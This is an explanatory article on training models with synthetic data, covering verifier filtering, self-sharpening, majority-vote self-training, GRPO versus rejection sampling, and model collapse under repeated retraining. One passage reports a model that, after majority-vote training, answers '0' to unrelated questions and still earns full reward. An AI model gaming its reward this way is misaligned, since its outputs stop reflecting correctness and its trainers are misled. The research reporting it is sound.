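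Li and colleagues saw a judge drift in this way when they trained a model to decide whether chatbot replies met requirements such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and it trained each round on its own earlier output. It accepted fewer replies every round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the replies had not changed and each critique looked reasonable on its own. Li and colleagues give no figures for this, and the inequality explains why the judge couldn't improve but not why it became harsher.

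A fixed judge can be noisy and still work. In another of their projects, a judge scored 1,000 replies 16 times each and gave identical verdicts for only 24% of them. Training on its scores still worked well because, as with a teacher's labels, random errors average out and leave only the consistent ones. Li and colleagues saw a consistent error when they trained a judge on right solutions from a model that wrote at length and wrong solutions from a terser one. The judge learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness, and balancing the sources fixed this.

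### What filtering does to the data

Take 1,000 answers from the generator that is right 60% of the time. The verifier accepts 540 of the 600 right answers and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, so 540 of the 620 accepted answers, or 87%, are right. In general, if the verifier accepts a share φ of right answers and ψ of wrong ones,

odds of being right after filtering = odds before × φ/ψ.

Here the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75. If φ and ψ are equal, the odds don't change, and filtering only throws data away.

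A second verifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise the share of right answers to 97%. If it made the same mistakes as the first, it would accept the same 80 wrong answers and the share would stay at 87%. A generator and a verifier that learned from similar data may also share a misconception, and answers based on it will pass no matter how many times the developer repeats the check.

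Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, turn the odds rule into a threshold on the generator's error rate. Accepted answers are mostly right when that rate is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ), which is 82% for the verifier above. They prove that with two classes, a linear classifier and unlimited generated examples, the learner classifies every input correctly when the error rate is below the threshold and every input incorrectly when it is above. The change is abrupt because the learner in effect takes a majority vote among accepted labels.

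One test of verification used a network trained on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that describe how it stretches space. The network's first guess was within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of new matrices. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close only 19.2% of the time. The network therefore often generated a good answer but failed to select it.

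Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the generator's first guesses. Training on ten million unchecked guesses, 50 times the original data, produced a model worse than the generator. Keeping only the guesses within 1% of the truth nearly doubled accuracy. Even with an error-prone verifier, the new model beat the generator, provided the verifier kept every right guess and rejected about half of the wrong ones. By the odds rule, only about a third of the accepted guesses were right. The threshold of one half therefore looks too strict for problems where wrong answers can differ from each other in many ways.

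A verifier's usefulness depends on whether it can tell a particular generator's good outputs from its bad ones, and a stronger model is not always better at this. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a news dataset and had it summarise all 307,000 articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries that overlapped most with human-written ones produced a better model than training on all the human summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to choose summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. A developer can estimate how well a verifier will work before training by measuring φ and ψ on a sample of outputs checked against real answers.

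### Lost variety

Filtering can also discard some kinds of correct answers more often than others. Suppose 90% of correct solutions use a common method and 10% use a rare one, and the verifier accepts 90% of the common solutions but only 30% of the rare ones. The rare method's share of accepted correct solutions falls to 3.6%. If the learner reproduces that mix and the same verifier filters its output, the share falls to 1.2%.

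Even a perfect verifier shifts the data towards easy questions. If a generator solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the first yields nine times as many accepted answers. In *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), hard problems made up 34 of 100 training questions but only 595 of 7,961 accepted answers. Limiting the number of answers per question can help. *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge computer code, reports a score of 51.2 after training on every correct response and 67.2 after keeping at most five per question.

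### The limit set by the verifier's bias

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse repeated retraining when an imperfect verifier filters the generated data in every round. In their linear regression, the verifier has its own set of coefficients and accepts a generated example if the outcome is close enough to what those coefficients predict. One round of filtering reduces the variance of the learner's estimate but pulls the estimate towards the verifier's coefficients. Over many rounds, as the amount of accepted data grows, the estimate converges to those coefficients.

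Suppose the true value of a single coefficient is 10, the verifier's value is 10.5, and each round halves the distance to 10.5. Here are two learners with different starting points:

| Round | Poor initial estimate | Error | Good initial estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 2.00 | 9.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 10.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 10.88 | 0.88 | 10.33 | 0.33 |
| Limit | 10.50 | 0.50 | 10.50 | 0.50 |

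The poor estimate improves throughout, while the good one improves for one round and ends up worse than it began. With a stricter verifier, both would still end up at 10.5, but sooner.

Yi and colleagues tried this with an image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. Their verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and in each of 40 rounds they kept the 10% of generated images it rated most realistic. With a verifier that had seen 60,000 real digits, the FID fell to 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly. With weaker verifiers, they stopped improving early or got worse.

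The generator improved because the verifier was trained on 120 times as many real images. Those images influenced the generator only through the verifier's decisions about which generated images to keep. Yi and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to the verifier rejecting too many digits in styles that were harder to generate.

### How a model can improve without an outside check

Language models sometimes improve by training on answers they selected themselves. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as sharpening, which shifts a model towards responses that it scores highly, for example by the probability it gives to the whole response. Sharpening adds no information, so it is consistent with the information limit, but it can make a good answer easier to produce.

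For example, suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it splits evenly between ten continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After B, it gives the same continuation 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to A and a 6% answer. Drawing ten complete answers and keeping the most likely one finds the 36% answer 99% of the time. Fine-tuning on answers found this way trains the model to produce them without the search. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the most likely answer.

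In one experiment, researchers drew 50 responses per question from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and fine-tuned it on the most likely ones. Compared with choosing the most likely word at each step, this raised accuracy by 19% in relative terms on a set of competition mathematics problems, but by only 2% on grade-school problems. These figures are from the best point during training, so they slightly overstate the benefit. The most likely response isn't always the best, as the eigenvalue experiment showed. It can also be a short one that skips the reasoning, which made some models' answers worse.

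Whether self-checking works depends on what *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the generation-verification gap. This is the accuracy of the answers a model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. For the verifier in the first example, the gap is 87 − 60 = 27 points. Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from a range of models and had each model judge its own answers.

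- **Mathematics.** The smallest models gained nothing from almost any method of checking. Larger ones did gain.
- **Factual questions.** The gap was below one point for every size of Qwen2 model tested, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either.
- **Small sudoku puzzles.** Only the largest models gained. The largest Qwen2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and the answers it accepted were right 17 points more often.

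Repeating the process shrank the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models also became less likely to find a right answer even once in many attempts, which suggests that they were losing rare but correct answers.

### Majority voting

In majority voting, a developer draws many answers to the same question and treats the most common one as correct. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The most common of 25 answers is right 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the most common answer is right 15% of the time. Training repeatedly on the most common answer pushes the model's accuracy towards 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

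Suppose a test has 70 questions of the first kind and 30 of the second. The model's average accuracy is 54% before training and approaches 70% after it. With 30 questions of the first kind and 70 of the second, accuracy falls from 46% to 30%. Even when average accuracy rises, the trained model never answers the other 30 questions correctly, though it used to do so 40% of the time.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this kind of training converges on the initial majority answer, assuming that the majority never changes and each update strengthens it. Each update multiplies the odds of that answer by up to a constant factor. Filtering with a useful verifier follows the same odds rule, but it multiplies the odds of the right answer rather than the most common one.

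Researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on the model's own majority answers worked as well as training on the true answers. Later, the model's answers to each problem agreed more often while its accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that removing the wrong majority answers stabilised training, but a developer needs the true answers to identify them.

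*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After long training on majority votes, a model answered "0" to unrelated science questions. On one question, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it received the full reward.

Researchers disagree about how general this collapse is. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that models that start out confident never collapse, even when trained much longer. Sharpening can also carry over between problems. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. The rewarded answers were mostly wrong, yet the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set.

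### Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning

A developer with a reliable verifier can use it in two main ways. Rejection sampling discards the answers the verifier rejects and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards trains on both, making accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

In GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, the model answers each question several times. Each answer's weight in training is its reward minus the average reward for that question's answers, divided by their standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six are right, the weights are 0.58 and −1.73. The right answers have a total weight of 3.46 in both cases, whereas rejection sampling would give the easier question three times as much weight as the harder one.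 If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the question has no effect.

Chaudhry compared the two methods on counting puzzles, using the same verifier and the same Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The main comparison used 73 training questions that the original model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. These are the results on 300 new puzzles:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
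| None | 67.3% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 66.9% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

Most of GRPO's gain came on the hardest third of the puzzles, where accuracy rose from 29% to 53%. Drawing fresh answers from the improving model, as in the three-round version, closed about 30% of the gap between the methods. Chaudhry also ran GRPO on a slightly larger set of questions with rewards that ignored correctness. Random rewards lowered accuracy to 47.7%. Rewarding any clearly stated final answer lowered it less, to 63.7%, but raised accuracy on randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%. Some reported gains from self-training may therefore come from tidier formatting.

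Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, had found rejection sampling competitive with GRPO. They traced GRPO's main advantage to dropping questions that the model always got wrong. Chaudhry's results don't necessarily contradict this. Xiong and colleagues drew fresh answers at every step and had a far larger pool of questions, while Chaudhry's basic version drew its answers once and didn't limit how many came from easy questions. Chaudhry's comparison also covers only one type of puzzle and one model.

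GRPO made Chaudhry's model more reliable without clearly extending what it could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the original model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%. However, this test left little room to detect new abilities because the original model already solved almost every puzzle.

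## What happens when models are retrained on their own samples many times?

If each model trains only on the previous model's samples, errors build up without limit and rare kinds of examples disappear. If the original data stay in the training set, the error levels off. If new real data also keep arriving, the error can shrink towards zero, but very slowly when most of the new data are generated.

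Most of the research on model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety over many rounds of retraining, compares two methods. Under replacement, each model trains only on the newest generated data. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original real data and everything generated so far.

### How the error grows

Suppose we have n real readings from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the model estimates the mean by averaging them. In each later round, the fitted model generates n values and we refit.

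Under replacement, each new average equals the previous one plus sampling noise with variance 1/n. The noise is independent across rounds, so the variances add. If the fit to the real data counts as the first round, the variance of the average after T rounds is T/n.

Under accumulation, the noise counts for less each time:

1. Before round t, the pool holds (t − 1)n values with average Y.
2. The model generates n more values around Y. Their average is Y + e, where e has variance 1/n.
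3. The new pooled average is ((t − 1)Y + Y + e)/t = Y + e/t.
4. Round t therefore adds a variance of only 1/(nt²).

The variance after T rounds is (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)/n. The sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, so the variance never exceeds 1.645/n.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, prove the same contrast for linear regression. They also consider a middle case, in which the dataset grows as fast as it does under accumulation but the latest model generates all of it. Round t then adds 1/(nt), and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. These are the variances for n = 100:

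| Rounds | Replacement | Growing dataset, all from the latest model | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0200 | 0.0150 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0293 | 0.0155 |
| 100 | 1.0000 | 0.0519 | 0.0163 |

Replacement can also be stable if the sample size grows fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that it must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. Doubling it every round keeps the variance below 2/n, but the tenth model then needs 512 times as much data as the first. If the estimator is substantially biased, the samples must grow even faster, because each round repeats the bias.

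### How variety disappears

Under replacement, a model also loses the spread of the data. Suppose the mean is known and each round estimates only the variance, from 100 values. By Xu and colleagues' formula, if the true variance is 1, the expected squared error of the estimated variance after T rounds is (1 + 2/100)ᵀ − 1. After 500 rounds that is about 20,000, because a few runs with enormous variances dominate the average. In a typical run, the estimated variance has fallen below 0.01, and the model generates almost the same value every time.

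This takes a long time with large samples. With a million values per round, a similar fall would take about five million rounds.

Rare items can disappear much sooner. An item with probability 0.01 is missing from a sample of 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, it gives a missing item zero probability, and under replacement the item cannot return. The chance that it has gone is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. Eventually only one item is left, and *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that an item that starts with probability q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q.

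Under accumulation, an item that appears in the real sample stays in the training set, so the chance of losing an item remains at 37%. Only new real data can bring back an item the original sample missed, unless the model can produce things it has never seen.

### The experiments that started the dispute

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations.

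The paper measures performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Performance worsened when later generations trained without any of the original text. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean either a range of losses or a rise from one level to the other. When a random 10% of the original text was kept in each generation, the loss was minor.

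In one example, the prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued with a muddled passage about architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The experiment used beam search to generate text, which looks for highly probable continuations, so rare wording would disappear faster than under random sampling. But the prompts always came from the real articles, which kept each generation partly tied to the original data.

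Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old data or was added to it. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. A sampling temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely.

| Model | First round | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 10, replacement |
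|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Dataset size doesn't explain the difference. When the latest model generated a dataset as large as the accumulated one, the GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18 by round 4.

The fall in loss under accumulation doesn't show that the generated stories were useful, because the models also trained for longer as the data grew. In a test with a fifth of the stories, one pass over the original data gave a loss of 2.56. Accumulating data until round 4 lowered it to 2.28, but three passes over the original data lowered it to 1.99. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment measures drift from those stories rather than from human writing.

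Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly in an experiment with pictures of faces, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### Opposite headlines from the same results

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count four meanings in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that narrows to one or a few kinds, output that drifts towards uniform randomness, and the amplification of artefacts from earlier models.

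When estimating a normal mean under accumulation, the variance of the estimate settles at 1.645/n. This is 64% more than the original data gave, and the estimate never recovers. The result counts as collapse if the word means lasting damage, but not if it means unlimited error.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same error curve. In 2023, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly retrained a face generator while keeping its real training data, and concluded that the real data only delayed an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that the error levelled off at a fairly low value, which they take as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

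Definitions can also change within a paper. The position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) examines the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' work, which defines early collapse as the loss of rare events and late collapse as convergence to a distribution unlike the original. One of the work's main results, that the expected error grows without limit, matches neither definition. As the example with 500 rounds shows, the expected error can become very large while nearly every run loses its variety.

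Even a measure of variety can fail to detect the loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator for six rounds on a mix of fresh real pictures of clothing and randomly perturbed generated ones. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The perturbations had moved other items into the "bag" category and moved real-looking bags away from its centre.

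### New real data

Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining on a mixture of real and generated data is stable if the first model is close enough to the truth and the share of real data is large enough. As a simplified example, suppose retraining on generated data alone would multiply a small error by 1.5. If 40% of the training data are real, the error is multiplied by about 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 and shrinks, but if 20% are real, it is multiplied by about 1.2 and grows. The first model must be good because this calculation holds only for small errors.

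Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir (2025) studied models fitted by maximum likelihood under accumulation without new real data. They proved that the error stays small if the samples are large enough and the family of models is sufficiently regular. For a fixed sample size, the guarantee holds for only a limited number of rounds.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact condition for normal distributions when new real data arrive mixed with generated data and nobody can tell them apart. Suppose the newest batch makes up a share w of the enlarged pool, and a fraction r of the batch is real. The generated values centre on the current estimate, and the real ones centre on the true value. Adding the batch therefore multiplies the old error by 1 − rw and adds new noise. The old error shrinks to zero only if the sum of r × w over all rounds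 is infinite.

With batches of equal size, w is roughly 1/t in round t. Any constant r above zero is enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. The real share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough, as 1/ln t does but 1/√t does not.

How fast the error shrinks depends on whether more than half of the data are real. The factors 1 − r/t multiply to about t^−r, so the square of the old error shrinks like t^−2r. The new noise adds a squared error that shrinks like 1/t, as in an ordinary average. When r is above one half, the noise is the larger part, and the total squared error falls at the normal rate. The old error is the larger part when r is below one half, and the total then falls more slowly. Halving it takes 32 times as much data if 10% of each batch is real, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 1% is. At exactly one half, the rate is slower than normal by a logarithmic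 factor.

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, derive an exact formula for the variance. It gives these figures after 100 rounds of 100 values each, when the first round is entirely real:

| Real share of each later round | Squared error, everything pooled | Squared error, real values only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 75% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
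| 10% | 0.0078 | 0.0009 |
| 0% | 0.0163 | 0.0100 |

The first 100 real values alone give an error of 0.0100. With a real share of 10%, the following rounds add another 990 real values, but pooling them with the generated values lowers the error only to 0.0078. Someone who could identify the real values and use only those would reach an error of 0.0009.

Turgeman and Tirer tested their predictions with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10. They began with 5,000 real photographs and added 5,000 images in each of eight more rounds. The FID, for which lower is better, started at 33.8. It fell to 9.7 when all the new images were real, to 13.5 when a quarter of them were generated, and to just above 27 when three quarters were. When all of them were generated, it rose to 39.7. Discarding the generated images would have given about 10.3 in the setting where a quarter were generated and 13.8 where three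 quarters were. The order of the four results matches the theory, but with three quarters generated the FID stopped improving after some rounds, which the theory does not predict. Each setting had only one series of runs.

Models can also train on each other's outputs. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model collapses if data from an unstable source can reach it through any chain of models. A model trained entirely on another model's output can remain stable if the other model learns only from stable sources.

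### When real data are not enough

These results assume that generated samples follow the fitted distribution, but developers often sample at a temperature below 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so if two outcomes have probabilities of 10% and 90%, the less likely one appears about 1.2% of the time.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) analyses accumulation with this kind of distortion. In its equations, new human data and the sampler move the model in different directions, and it settles between them. If an outcome has a true probability of 10% and the temperature is 0.5, the model's probability for it settles at 9.1% when nine tenths of the new data are human, 5.1% when half are, and 1.0% when one tenth are. Without human data, the outcome disappears. A constant share of human data prevents this but doesn't restore the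 true probability.

Marchi and colleagues also give an amount of human data that guarantees the model will end up close to this balance, but it is very conservative. When the rarest outcome has probability 0.001, the model is perfectly trained and the temperature is 1, the guarantee requires over two million human examples for each generated one. Yet under their equations, a model at that temperature reaches the true distribution with any constant share of human data.

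The most pessimistic result is strong model collapse, a term from a 2025 paper by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) summarises the paper as finding that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that larger models tend to make it worse. This seems to contradict Turgeman and Tirer, who find that a small proportion of *real* data is enough to avoid collapse.

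The two results make different assumptions about the generator. Suppose 1% of a dataset comes from a generator whose average is always wrong by 0.5. The pooled average is then wrong by 0.005, which adds 0.000025 to the squared error however large the dataset is. With a million values, the squared error is about 26 times what the real values alone would give. Collapse in this setting means that more data no longer helps. In Turgeman and Tirer's process, by contrast, the current model generates each new batch, so the generated data improve as the model does.

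The outcome also depends on the learning method. Amin and colleagues study empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data, counting every example equally. They prove that, for classification, repeated retraining with this method can stop improving the model when more than half of the new labels are model-generated, even though real labels keep arriving.

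Suppose the true rule is that values above 5 are positive, but the first classifier puts the boundary at 5.2 because its training data had no examples between 5 and 5.2. In later rounds, the classifier labels 60% of the new examples, and the rest have correct labels. Between 5 and 5.2, 60% of the labels are therefore wrong, so a learner that minimises its errors keeps the boundary at 5.2. If the classifier supplied only 40% of the labels, most would be right and the boundary would move to 5. An estimated average, by contrast, moves towards the true value even when only a minority of the data is real.

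The real labels still contain enough information to find the boundary. A learner that keeps its old classifier can identify any label that contradicts that classifier as real. Amin and colleagues construct algorithms that eventually learn the right rule as long as the share of generated labels is below 100%, although they don't consider how much computation the algorithms need.

Accumulation can also fail before a model is fitted. Analysts with thousands of variables often keep only those most strongly related to the outcome. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that generated outcomes can change this ranking, so that analysts discard variables that matter. Accumulating data prevents this only if the right variables still rank first in the pooled data.

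### How to weight real and generated data

A developer who can tell real data from generated data can weight them separately. Hengzhi He, Shirong Xu and Guang Cheng studied the best weights over many rounds. Suppose each round brings n new real values and n values generated by the previous model, and the developer discards all older data. If the previous estimate has variance V and the real values get a weight of w, the new variance is

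w²/n + (1 − w)² × (V + 1/n).

After many rounds, the variance settles at

[w² + (1 − w)²] / (n × [1 − (1 − w)²]).

The variance is lowest at w ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, where it equals 0.618/n. Equal weights give 0.667/n, and ignoring the generated values gives 1/n. The generated values help because they carry information from old real data that the developer no longer has. If the developer had kept the real data from all T rounds, the estimate would have a variance of 1/(Tn), and the generated values should get no weight.

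The choice is harder when nobody can tell real data from generated data. Amin and colleagues propose giving full weight to the first round, which is known to be real, and weighting each later round by the share of its data that is real. In the example where that share is 10%, this lowers the squared error from 0.0078 to about 0.0069. They prove that these weights beat equal weights when nearly all of the new data are generated. But most of the possible reduction, which would bring the error down to 0.0009, requires identifying which individual values are real.

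### Which case resembles real training data

Training sets for language models have grown. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, and they presume that both human and generated text accumulate in such datasets. Developers can also keep copies of web pages collected before language models were common. Pure replacement is therefore a poor description of how developers train new models, though it could describe a project that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own latest output.

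The closest match to real web text is a setting where data accumulates and new human text arrives alongside unlabelled generated text, as in Turgeman and Tirer's model. But real web text differs from that model in ways that could help or harm. People choose which outputs to publish, and developers filter what they collect, so generated text may be better than a random sample. It may also be less varied, because chatbots often sample at low temperatures. A language model also has to learn many rare facts, and it can lose them long before its average error changes much.

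Developers have more control over text they generate themselves, since they know which documents are generated and can weight or check them. For text from the open web, the harm depends heavily on the share that is generated, and none of these studies measures that share. In the normal model, removing generated data improves accuracy by at most a constant factor while most new data are real. Once most new data are generated, the benefit grows with the size of the dataset. At a million values, with 90% to 95% of new data generated, identifying the real ones increases the effective sample size about a thousandfold.
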